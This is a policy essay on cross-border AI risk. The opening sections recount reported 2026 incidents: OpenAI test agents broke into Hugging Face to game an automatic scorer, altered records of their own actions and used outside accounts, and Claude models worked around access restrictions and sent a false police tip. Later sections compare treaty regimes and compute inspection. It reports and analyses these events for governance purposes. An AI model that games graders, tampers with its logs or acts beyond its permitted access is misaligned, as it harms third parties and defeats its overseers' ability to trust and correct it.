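The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for many other organisations, so the damage could have spread widely, but it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users download. It had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

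Others affected had even less to do with the test. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 28 July update to its first announcement that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. As in the economic examples, most of the people at risk had no say in the precautions.

Safeguards on other companies' models, and perhaps on OpenAI's own, also hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, which they could download and run on their own computers. Misuse of open-weight models is harder to control, but in this case such a model helped the victim investigate.

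### What the companies disclosed, and to whom

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' first accounts differed on how the break-in began, and that OpenAI did not say on 21 July what data its agents had accessed or for how long. OpenAI said that day that the models had been looking for the answers to their test.

The reports of 26 August revised that account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI disclosed how long it had been unaware of the break-in. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. They also concluded that the agents could already produce answers without solving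 the problems, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could pass those answers off as legitimate. A database compiled from July's press coverage would have listed a motive that the investigators later rejected.

OpenAI still did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the outside review covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

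No authority was clearly entitled to a report. California's SB 53 covers only critical safety incidents, and an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share four categories of critical incident, three of which require serious actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

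In July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had concealed anything. By late August, outsiders knew that the agents had altered records of their own actions, although OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people as well as the automatic scorer. The law therefore makes the duty to report depend on facts that may emerge only from the investigation a report would start. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything unexpected that could change a government's view of the risks, even if nobody was hurt.

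European officials seem to have learned of the incidents quickly. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a European Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of finding the connection to Hugging Face. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which could compel answers to the questions that METR and Redwood agreed not to ask.

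### A matter of collective security?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the case and released it on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met to discuss AI. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, argues that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He argues that all three were present in this case, in a real system outside the laboratory.

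The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its greater worry is that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide it. If so, today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the containment of these agents as evidence that people could contain more capable ones.

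It also suggests that a failure in one place could spread to other organisations and countries. Companies' own management may therefore no longer be enough, and AI safety may have to be treated partly as collective security, which normally means that states treat a threat to one of them as a threat to all. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern.

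The Hugging Face case is better evidence of spread between organisations than between countries, since both companies have their headquarters in the United States. A less harmful episode better illustrates a failure that crossed national borders. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI's agents occupied a disused German-language website for two months in the spring and left about 18,000 posts there, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks. The company has sent the European Commission a report, but the Commission would not say when.

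Because nothing was stolen, it was unclear whether the incident had to be reported. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, but none that obviously applies to odd behaviour without consequences. The AI Act's duties also begin only when a developer puts a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI believes the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, and that the company is working with dozens of regulators on the issue.

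### "Corporate (mis)behavior"

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the panel drew the wrong lesson, because the system did what its makers had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few rules, they argue, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. They say that calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model and makes ordinary negligence look like an unexplained technical problem. In their view, liability for corporate misconduct is already enough reason to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe.

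Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel interprets the agents' written reasoning. The brief warns that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand, but later describes agents as willingly making a sacrifice for the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that these texts show only what the model computes as a likely continuation. Hugging Face's losses are the same whichever side is right. But if the written reasoning is a poor guide to what an agent will do, OpenAI's new monitoring, which relies heavily on reading it, will catch less than the company hopes.

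The panel acknowledges that liability can put some of the costs on those responsible, but sees difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm to pay. The last difficulty hardly matters here, because OpenAI could easily pay for damage of this size. Identifying who was responsible might have been harder. Hugging Face did not know until OpenAI called, although its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and might have worked it out. A small firm without such investigators might never have learned whom to sue.

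### Evidence that would decide between them

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a careful company would have had the same trouble, and less about what OpenAI did. To help settle this, researchers could rerun the test in a properly isolated copy, give some agents solvable problems and others impossible ones, and explicitly forbid some agents in each group to leave. If agents with a solvable problem and a clear prohibition always stayed inside, ordinary care would probably have prevented the accident. If many of them left anyway, careful companies would have the problem too.

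Some of the existing evidence favours Tucker and colleagues. Forlini reports that 93% of the problems the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. That is a big effect for ordinary precautions, but it may not be enough for a company that runs agents on a large scale. If one run in 50 went wrong without the precautions and one in 5,000 with them, a million runs a day would still produce 200 failures a day.

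Other findings support the panel's view. OpenAI's reviews of past training showed that cheating had increased over the training runs leading up to the incident, and that in May agents had looked for forbidden internet access while working on tasks unrelated to hacking. This suggests that the agents acquired the habit in training, though critics could fairly reply that OpenAI chose how to train them.

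The missing documents matter as much as any experiment. The panel's more serious reading requires that the agents broke an explicit rule, and their instructions would show whether they did. OpenAI's internal messages from 27 June would show why staff let the test continue and whether they had considered the risk to outsiders. The best evidence on liability would be a claim by someone like the owner of one of the four borrowed accounts. If that person could find out what had happened and recover the cost, the existing law would look much stronger. None of this evidence can settle who should bear the cost of an accident that a careful company could not have prevented, because that is a question about values.

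### Anthropic's late discoveries

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests, which makes it harder to treat the case as one company's lapse. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 records. Unlike incident databases, a review like this provides a total against which to compare the number of failures.

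Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further episodes from tests and from the company's own use of its Claude models. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its earlier incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the White House directed AI firms to secure their systems.

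In one of these cases, from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police website a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it did no harm. If detectives had believed it, they could have spent those two months on a false lead, with no way of knowing that it came from a machine.

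The delay was far longer than the week or so OpenAI took to notice the attack on Hugging Face, perhaps because a single web form attracts less attention than hundreds of agents. This suggests that small failures are the most likely to be missing from the record. Anthropic also withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names outsiders cannot check the company's judgement that the impact was minimal.

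### From two cases to larger dangers

A single case can be strong evidence that something happens at all. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that breakouts of this kind are common, occurring in half of all years, and a 90% chance that they are rare, occurring in one year out of 20. If she sees one in the first year, she should raise her estimate of the chance that they are common from 10% to about 53%. But the case would hardly change her mind about whether agents will ever cause a catastrophe, because people on both sides of that question could have expected a limited break-in like this one.

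One case is very weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If break-ins as serious as the one at Hugging Face happen independently at a steady rate, seeing one in a year is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The rate is also unlikely to be steady, since the models, the safeguards and the number of agents all change within months. Anthropic's cases don't narrow the range much because most of them were far milder.

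The cases are more useful for correcting particular steps in a risk model. They are counterexamples to the assumption that a developer would notice an escaped agent before it reached another company. They also contradict the assumption that nobody could stop such agents, since Hugging Face's security staff did so within days. A hospital or a small government agency might not be able to, and the harm in a worse case would depend on whom the agents reached and how soon anyone noticed.

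The time between discovery and warning therefore matters. Hugging Face learned the attacker's identity because OpenAI chose to share it, and the police in Philadelphia had to wait to hear from Anthropic. Governments must already notify one another of some other cross-border dangers, but if an AI agent entered a foreign ministry's systems, the ministry would, for now, depend mostly on a company choosing to tell it.

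## Treaties and institutions for other cross-border dangers

Governments argued about harm from foreign companies long before AI. They have developed a general legal duty to prevent such harm, and separate systems for nuclear accidents, epidemics, the ozone layer and air travel. People who propose international institutions for AI borrow from all of these.

### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s and 1930s a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, about seven miles away. Canada agreed in 1935 to pay $350,000 for damage before 1932, and the two governments asked three arbitrators to settle the rest. The arbitrators, whose award appears in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so they drew on disputes between American states. They concluded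 that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another country by fumes, if the consequences are serious and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury.

The arbitrators held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter. This matters for AI because private firms build most of the leading models.

In 1938 the arbitrators told the governments that the data were inadequate, and got more than two extra years to decide. Scientists then placed gas recorders down the valley and used balloons and aeroplanes to sample the smoke. They found that the gas usually came down most heavily at nine or ten in the morning, as the sun warmed the ground, which explained why cutting the smelter's emissions early in the day helped. The arbitrators used this work to set permanent controls on the smelter.

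### What due diligence requires

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, turned the principle into a set of articles in *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under the articles, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to other countries from activities on its territory, or at least to minimise the risk.

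This is a duty of due diligence. A state has to take the care expected of a good government, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The required care increases with the danger, and the articles explicitly cover activities with a low probability of disaster. Rich states have to do more than poor ones. A government also has to look for dangerous activities, so it is not excused if it overlooks a risk that any well-informed observer would have seen.

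The state must require a company to get permission before starting a dangerous activity, and again before making a major change to it. The state must base its decision on an assessment that includes harm abroad. Countries at risk can take part in designing the precautions but cannot veto the activity.

If applied to AI, these rules would require the United States or China to license dangerous training runs and to consider how a failure would affect people in other countries. The European and American laws on frontier AI do not require such licenses.

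However, the articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. In its example of a weapons store, the articles cover the risk that the store will blow up, but not a decision to use the weapons. An AI agent that escapes and shuts down a foreign power grid looks more like the explosion, while a criminal's use of a published model looks more like the decision to use the weapons. Whether damage to data alone counts as physical is open to argument.

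The articles are also not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023) reports in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly took note of them, and no convention has followed. Courts nevertheless treat the basic duty to prevent environmental harm as binding custom. Governments disagree about whether a similar duty applies to computer networks. France, Germany and Japan are among those that accept one, while others see too little state practice to support it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* reports that the International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025, and that its first report, in April 2026, acknowledged a lack of clarity.

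The International Court of Justice strengthened this duty in July 2025, when it advised that states owe "stringent" due diligence over greenhouse gases, including those that private companies emit. The law firm Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) quotes the court's view that the duty still applies when many activities contribute to the harm. The court also agreed that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. That standard would help a country worried about AI, since there are plausible indications of many AI risks but few firm probabilities. However, the opinion is about the environment and is not binding.

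In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They derive this obligation from the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The argument works only if that principle is part of general international law, and they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content. Even if the obligation exists, a government could claim that weak rules satisfy it, and no court has automatic power to decide otherwise.

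Luo (2026) makes a more modest proposal for preventing hostile operations that use AI but fall short of war. It would use due diligence as the legal basis and oversight of computing power as the practical tool, without stretching the definition of an armed attack.

### Proving who caused the harm

A country that wants compensation has to show that another state's conduct caused its loss. The International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two tests. Factual causation is met if the harm would not have happened without the conduct, and legal causation is met if the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible.

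Suppose a developer in country A publishes a model's weights. A gang in country B removes the safeguards, rents servers in country C and shuts down a hospital in country D. If the gang could have used a similar model from somewhere else, the attack might have happened anyway, so the factual link to A is weak. The legal link is also weak, because the gang made its own decision to attack after the model was released. Country C can argue that it did not know about the servers. The International Court of Justice left room for that defence in 1949, when it said that a state must not "allow knowingly" its territory to be used against other states' rights.

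The hospital might not even discover that the attackers used AI. At Trail, by contrast, everyone knew where the smelter was, and recorders could track the gas downwind. The best evidence about an AI system is usually in the logs of the companies that built or hosted it. Hugging Face, for example, learned who had attacked it only because OpenAI called.

The Commission's articles make this somewhat easier, because they place more of the burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place. A country can also complain that a neighbour lacks proper controls without showing that a particular model has harmed it. That kind of complaint can lead to better rules, but not to compensation for the hospital. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars of responsible AI have focused much more on preventing harm than on liability and compensation afterwards, especially across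 borders.

States have sometimes accepted blame when the cause of the harm was obvious. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. For most other dangers, governments have preferred special arrangements that do not depend on a lawsuit.

### Early notice of nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety, the country where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries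 at risk what happened, where and when. It can tell them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Raters look at harm to people and the environment, damage inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed, so they can rate a near miss even if nothing leaked.

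Each country rates its own nuclear accidents on the international scale, and early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then 5, and did not raise it to 7, the same rating as Chernobyl, until a month after the tsunami. The scale is therefore more useful for explaining an accident to the public than for deciding what to do in the first days.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no inspectors and no penalties. In the autumn of 2017, laboratories across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied being the source and no country gave notice of an accident. It was also unclear whether the Convention required notice, since the amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health.

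Notice of a nuclear accident is a weakest-link good, because the world's warning is only as reliable as the least candid country with a reactor. Detection is closer to a best-shot good, since one Swedish power station was enough to alert everyone. States that give notice do so mainly out of self-interest, because they want the same from their neighbours and a large radioactive release is almost impossible to hide. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers, by contrast, leaves no airborne trace that a third country could measure.

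### Outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations, which took their modern form in 2005, bind 196 countries. A government that finds a worrying outbreak assesses whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO can also follow up unofficial reports, and a government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. Outside experts advise the WHO's director-general on whether to declare an international emergency.

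COVID-19 exposed the limits of these rules. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019. It asked China about the cases the next day and got a reply on 3 January, after the deadline. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's experts met two days later but could not agree on whether to declare an emergency, and the director-general declared one on 30 January. An independent panel later concluded that the declaration could have come about a week earlier. It also found that most countries then wasted February, so faster notice alone would not have been enough.

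The International Health Regulations set no penalty for failing to report an outbreak, and a country that reports one can be worse off for doing so. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

A government might keep quiet about an outbreak because reporting it would cost the country more than it saves. Suppose, hypothetically, that reporting costs a country $1 billion in lost travel and trade, and cuts the chance of an epidemic from 20% to 5%. An epidemic would cost the country $3 billion and the rest of the world $100 billion. On average, reporting saves the country 15% of $3 billion, or $450 million, which is less than it loses, and saves everyone else $15 billion. A fund that paid the country more than $550 million to report would make reporting worthwhile for it, and other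 countries could finance the payment for a small fraction of what they save.

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, adding a higher level of alert and a mechanism for financing poorer countries' preparations, but the United States rejected the changes. Surveillance of new diseases is a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the country that does it least well, and countries supply it mostly out of self-interest. They assess their own readiness, and visits by outside evaluators are voluntary.

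Similarly, a company or government that discloses an AI incident may face investigations and lose customers, while others get most of the benefit from the warning.

### Trade penalties and payments for the ozone layer

Refrigerators and spray cans once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it comes from. Protecting the ozone layer is therefore a summation good, and every country has a reason to free ride.

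Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed to stop trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Poorer members had about ten more years to comply than richer ones, and from 1991 a fund paid for by richer members covered the extra costs of poorer ones.

In the earlier example of a summation good, an effort costs a country 3 and gives each of five countries 1, so a country that joins loses 2 overall. Now suppose members impose a trade penalty by refusing to trade with outsiders, and each refusal costs an outsider 0.75. If two countries are members, an outsider loses 1.5 in trade and still does better to stay out. If three are members, it loses 2.25 and does better to join. Once all five are in, no country wants to leave, because it would lose 3 in trade to save 2. The penalty therefore works only after three countries have joined for other reasons.

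The United States had its own reasons to join the Montreal Protocol. Its government calculated that cutting CFCs would prevent so many skin cancers that it would pay off even if the country acted alone, and American chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty's fund for poorer countries gave them a reason to join too. Every UN member state has now joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls.

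The worst known breach of the treaty came after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production of the chemical CFC-11, but in 2018 scientists found that emissions of it were rising. A year later they used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell again. The treaty recovered because scientists could check countries' reports against measurements of the atmosphere.

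### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards for pilots' licences, aircraft and air traffic control. A country that does not follow a standard must declare the difference. Since 1999 ICAO has audited governments to see whether they have the laws, inspectors and training to supervise their airlines. It publishes the results and flags the most serious failings.

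The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but governments can refuse to let the airline's planes land in their countries. After an audit of Thailand in 2015 found that officials had not checked airlines properly, Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights. ICAO flagged the country that June, and in December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening routes there. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

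Safety is a weakest-link good for a passenger who flies through several countries, but the right to land at a foreign airport is a club good that a government can withhold. Inspection made Thailand's failings public, and the threat of losing business gave the country a reason to correct them.

The audits did not prevent the two Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019. Auditors assess a country's system of supervision, not each aircraft design. Other countries had largely relied on the American regulator's approval of the aircraft. After the second crash, China and many others grounded it before the United States did.

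The table sets out what each of these systems would need in order to work for AI.

| System | Type of public good | What made states comply | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice of nuclear accidents | Weakest-link for notice, best-shot for detection | Self-interest, because neighbours can detect a release | A way for outsiders to detect serious incidents |
| International Health Regulations | Weakest-link | Self-interest, which travel bans weaken | Protection or payment for those who report early |
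| Montreal Protocol | Summation | Trade penalties and payment | Something that outsiders need and members can withhold |
| ICAO audits | Weakest-link, enforced through a club good | Inspection, backed by loss of access to markets | Large markets that turn away models from badly supervised countries |

### Institutions proposed for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions when almost no such bodies existed. A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what scientists agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization, modelled on ICAO and the IAEA, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to the technology, as Gavi does for vaccines. An AI Safety Project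 would bring researchers together, as the European physics laboratory CERN does.

Of these, the safety project comes closest to supplying a best-shot good, and a few rich countries could pay for it. The standards body is harder to establish because it deals with a weakest-link good. Ho and colleagues doubted that the body could keep its standards up to date and were unsure what would persuade countries to join.

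The Thai case suggests closing markets to countries that fail an audit. But Thailand needed access to Japan and the United States much more than they needed access to Thailand. An AI audit would most need to influence the United States and China, which have the largest home markets and the strongest models. The European Union could still ban an American model, as it can ban an unsafe airline, if it were willing to go without the model.

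Another idea is a framework convention, in which states first agree on a general aim and add specific duties later. Governments did this for the climate with a convention in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a plan for its emissions every five years and make its best efforts to carry it out. The International Court of Justice advised that countries cannot put whatever they like in these plans, and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The first joint review, in 2023, found that countries were not on track to meet the agreement's goals.

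AI has no equivalent of the 1.5°C limit, because governments have not agreed on a risk tolerance. Without one, nobody could judge whether national plans were collectively sufficient. The climate timetable is also far too slow for a technology that changes within months. A framework convention can lead to a protocol quickly, though, as governments showed when they signed the ozone convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later. Few companies made CFCs, and substitutes were in development. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no safe substitute to sell.

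The most extensive borrowing is in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. They propose a platform under the UN that would, among other things:

- classify AI risks on a common scale, with INES as the precedent
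- share reports of risks and incidents, as countries do under the Health Regulations
- coordinate emergency action, such as suspending dangerous experiments, halting the use of a model or freezing funds

A common scale would be fairly easy to introduce, and the most useful part of the nuclear scale to copy is the rating for lost layers of protection. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, so it would rate low on a scale based only on damage. But several of OpenAI's controls failed in succession, and a scale that counted those failures would show how much worse the incident could have been. Raters would have to rely more on judgement than nuclear engineers do, because AI incidents have no measure like the amount of radiation released. Countries or companies that rated their own incidents would also be tempted to choose low ratings.

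An international rule requiring notice within 24 hours would depend on national reporting laws. A health ministry hears about an outbreak from doctors and laboratories, but a government usually hears about an AI incident from the company responsible, if at all. California's 15-day deadline for critical incidents would make a 24-hour international rule nearly meaningless, because the government could wait two weeks to learn of an incident. Domestic deadlines would have to be much shorter and cover escapes that have not yet hurt anyone.

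The proposed emergency powers go well beyond those of the WHO, which can only recommend measures. Many governments ignored its advice on travel during the pandemic. The World Internet Conference credits the Health Regulations with improving the response to crises but does not examine what happened in Wuhan. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for transparency, although that treaty has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The proposal does acknowledge that AI needs new arrangements, not just copies of old ones.

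### What inspectors can count

The IAEA's inspectors audit nuclear material by weighing it, sealing containers, watching stores with cameras and comparing the results with the operator's records. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Taking that much would leave less material than the records show.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a country's consumption of a chemical is

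production + imports − exports.

Each term is a number of tonnes that officials can compare with factory and customs records, and they can check the total against air samples.

Neither method works for a model's weights. A thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so nothing goes missing. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable disk. Inspectors who found the disk would have to run the model to learn what it could do, and even then it might perform below its true ability.

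Counting can fail for physical material too. Before 1991, Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites. The IAEA later gained wider rights to visit undeclared sites in countries that agree to such visits. An AI treaty would face a worse version of this problem, because a copied model can run in an ordinary office.

### Chips and computing centres

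Supporters of an AI treaty reply that inspectors could monitor the equipment needed to build a frontier model. A training run that uses 100,000 advanced chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling, draws 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A computing centre of that size needs a large building, a strong grid connection and cooling equipment that satellites can see. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can supply. A register could track the chips from the factory to the computing centre.

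The countries that control the supply of chips could also sell them only to members of a treaty, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. In 2023 Ho and colleagues noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. Those controls show that the supply can be restricted, but also that it would be hard to use this power for a shared purpose. China has reason to see any new restriction as an attempt to hold it back, and to build its own supply. A treaty that offered chips in return for inspection would be easier to accept than one that only withheld them.

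Inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are used for, because the same centre can train a dangerous model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. Inspectors could ask the operator to keep sealed records of the work and then rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If a secret project took up 1% of the work periods, a check of 300 random periods would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This assumes that the operator cannot fake the records or move the project to chips that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors would also need a way to check the work without learning the company's secrets.

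The equipment needed to train a model to a given level of performance becomes easier to hide over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of such training falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a run that needed 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in four years and draw 1.4 megawatts, which would be easy to hide among ordinary data centres. Treaty inspectors could therefore monitor frontier training for as long as it stayed large, but they would gradually lose the ability to detect the training of models that matched earlier frontier models and could still be dangerous.

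Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it, so inspection is most useful before the weights leave the developer's computers, while a government can still require tests, better security or a delay. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring between rival great powers to be very difficult, though they thought the powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The first inspections would have to cover only a small number of very large computing centres, most of them in two countries. Once a model has leaked, other countries need prompt notice of what it can do, so that they can repair their systems before someone uses the model against them.

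## What governments have done together about AI

Since 2023, governments have held summits, linked their testing institutes, and created a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations. Almost none of these steps requires anyone to make an AI system safer, and no government has yet accepted international inspection of its computing centres.

| Date | Step | What it obliges governments to do |
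|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration | Nothing; they state that they will work together on the risks of frontier AI |
| May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU agree in Seoul to link their testing institutes | Nothing; cooperation is voluntary |
| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens a treaty on AI for signature | Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
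| August 2025 | The UN General Assembly creates a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue | Nothing; governments may ignore the findings |
| September 2026 | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | To set up the channel and hold talks, as a political promise |
| November 2026 | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Nothing yet |

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, wrote the only treaty in the table. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in 2024, but it binds only those that ratify it. They do not have to apply it to national security and can choose how to apply it to private companies. A country could therefore comply with the treaty without licensing any training runs.

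### Summits, a scientific panel and a forum

The United States and China signed the declaration at the first AI summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park. Governments at the summit also backed the work that became the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to state in advance what level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and to stop work on a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Nobody could enforce this promise, and none of the frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed stated such a level.

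Agreement between governments weakened in Paris in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's final statement. Britain complained that the statement did not address national security enough. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, American officials did not reject global governance outright until that September, at the Security Council. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026 (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the change in the summits' theme from "safety" to "action" and then "impact", but thought it might be only cosmetic.

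Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, told a session in New Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on their practices under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He called shared incident reporting one of the most important things to build next. The next AI summit will be in Switzerland in 2027.

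The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer basis than the summits because a General Assembly resolution sets its terms. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the main terms. The panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel reports every year, covers only non-military uses of AI, and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel plans its next annual report for May 2027, which is a long wait in this field, but it can publish short briefs in between, as it did on the OpenAI agents' break-in.

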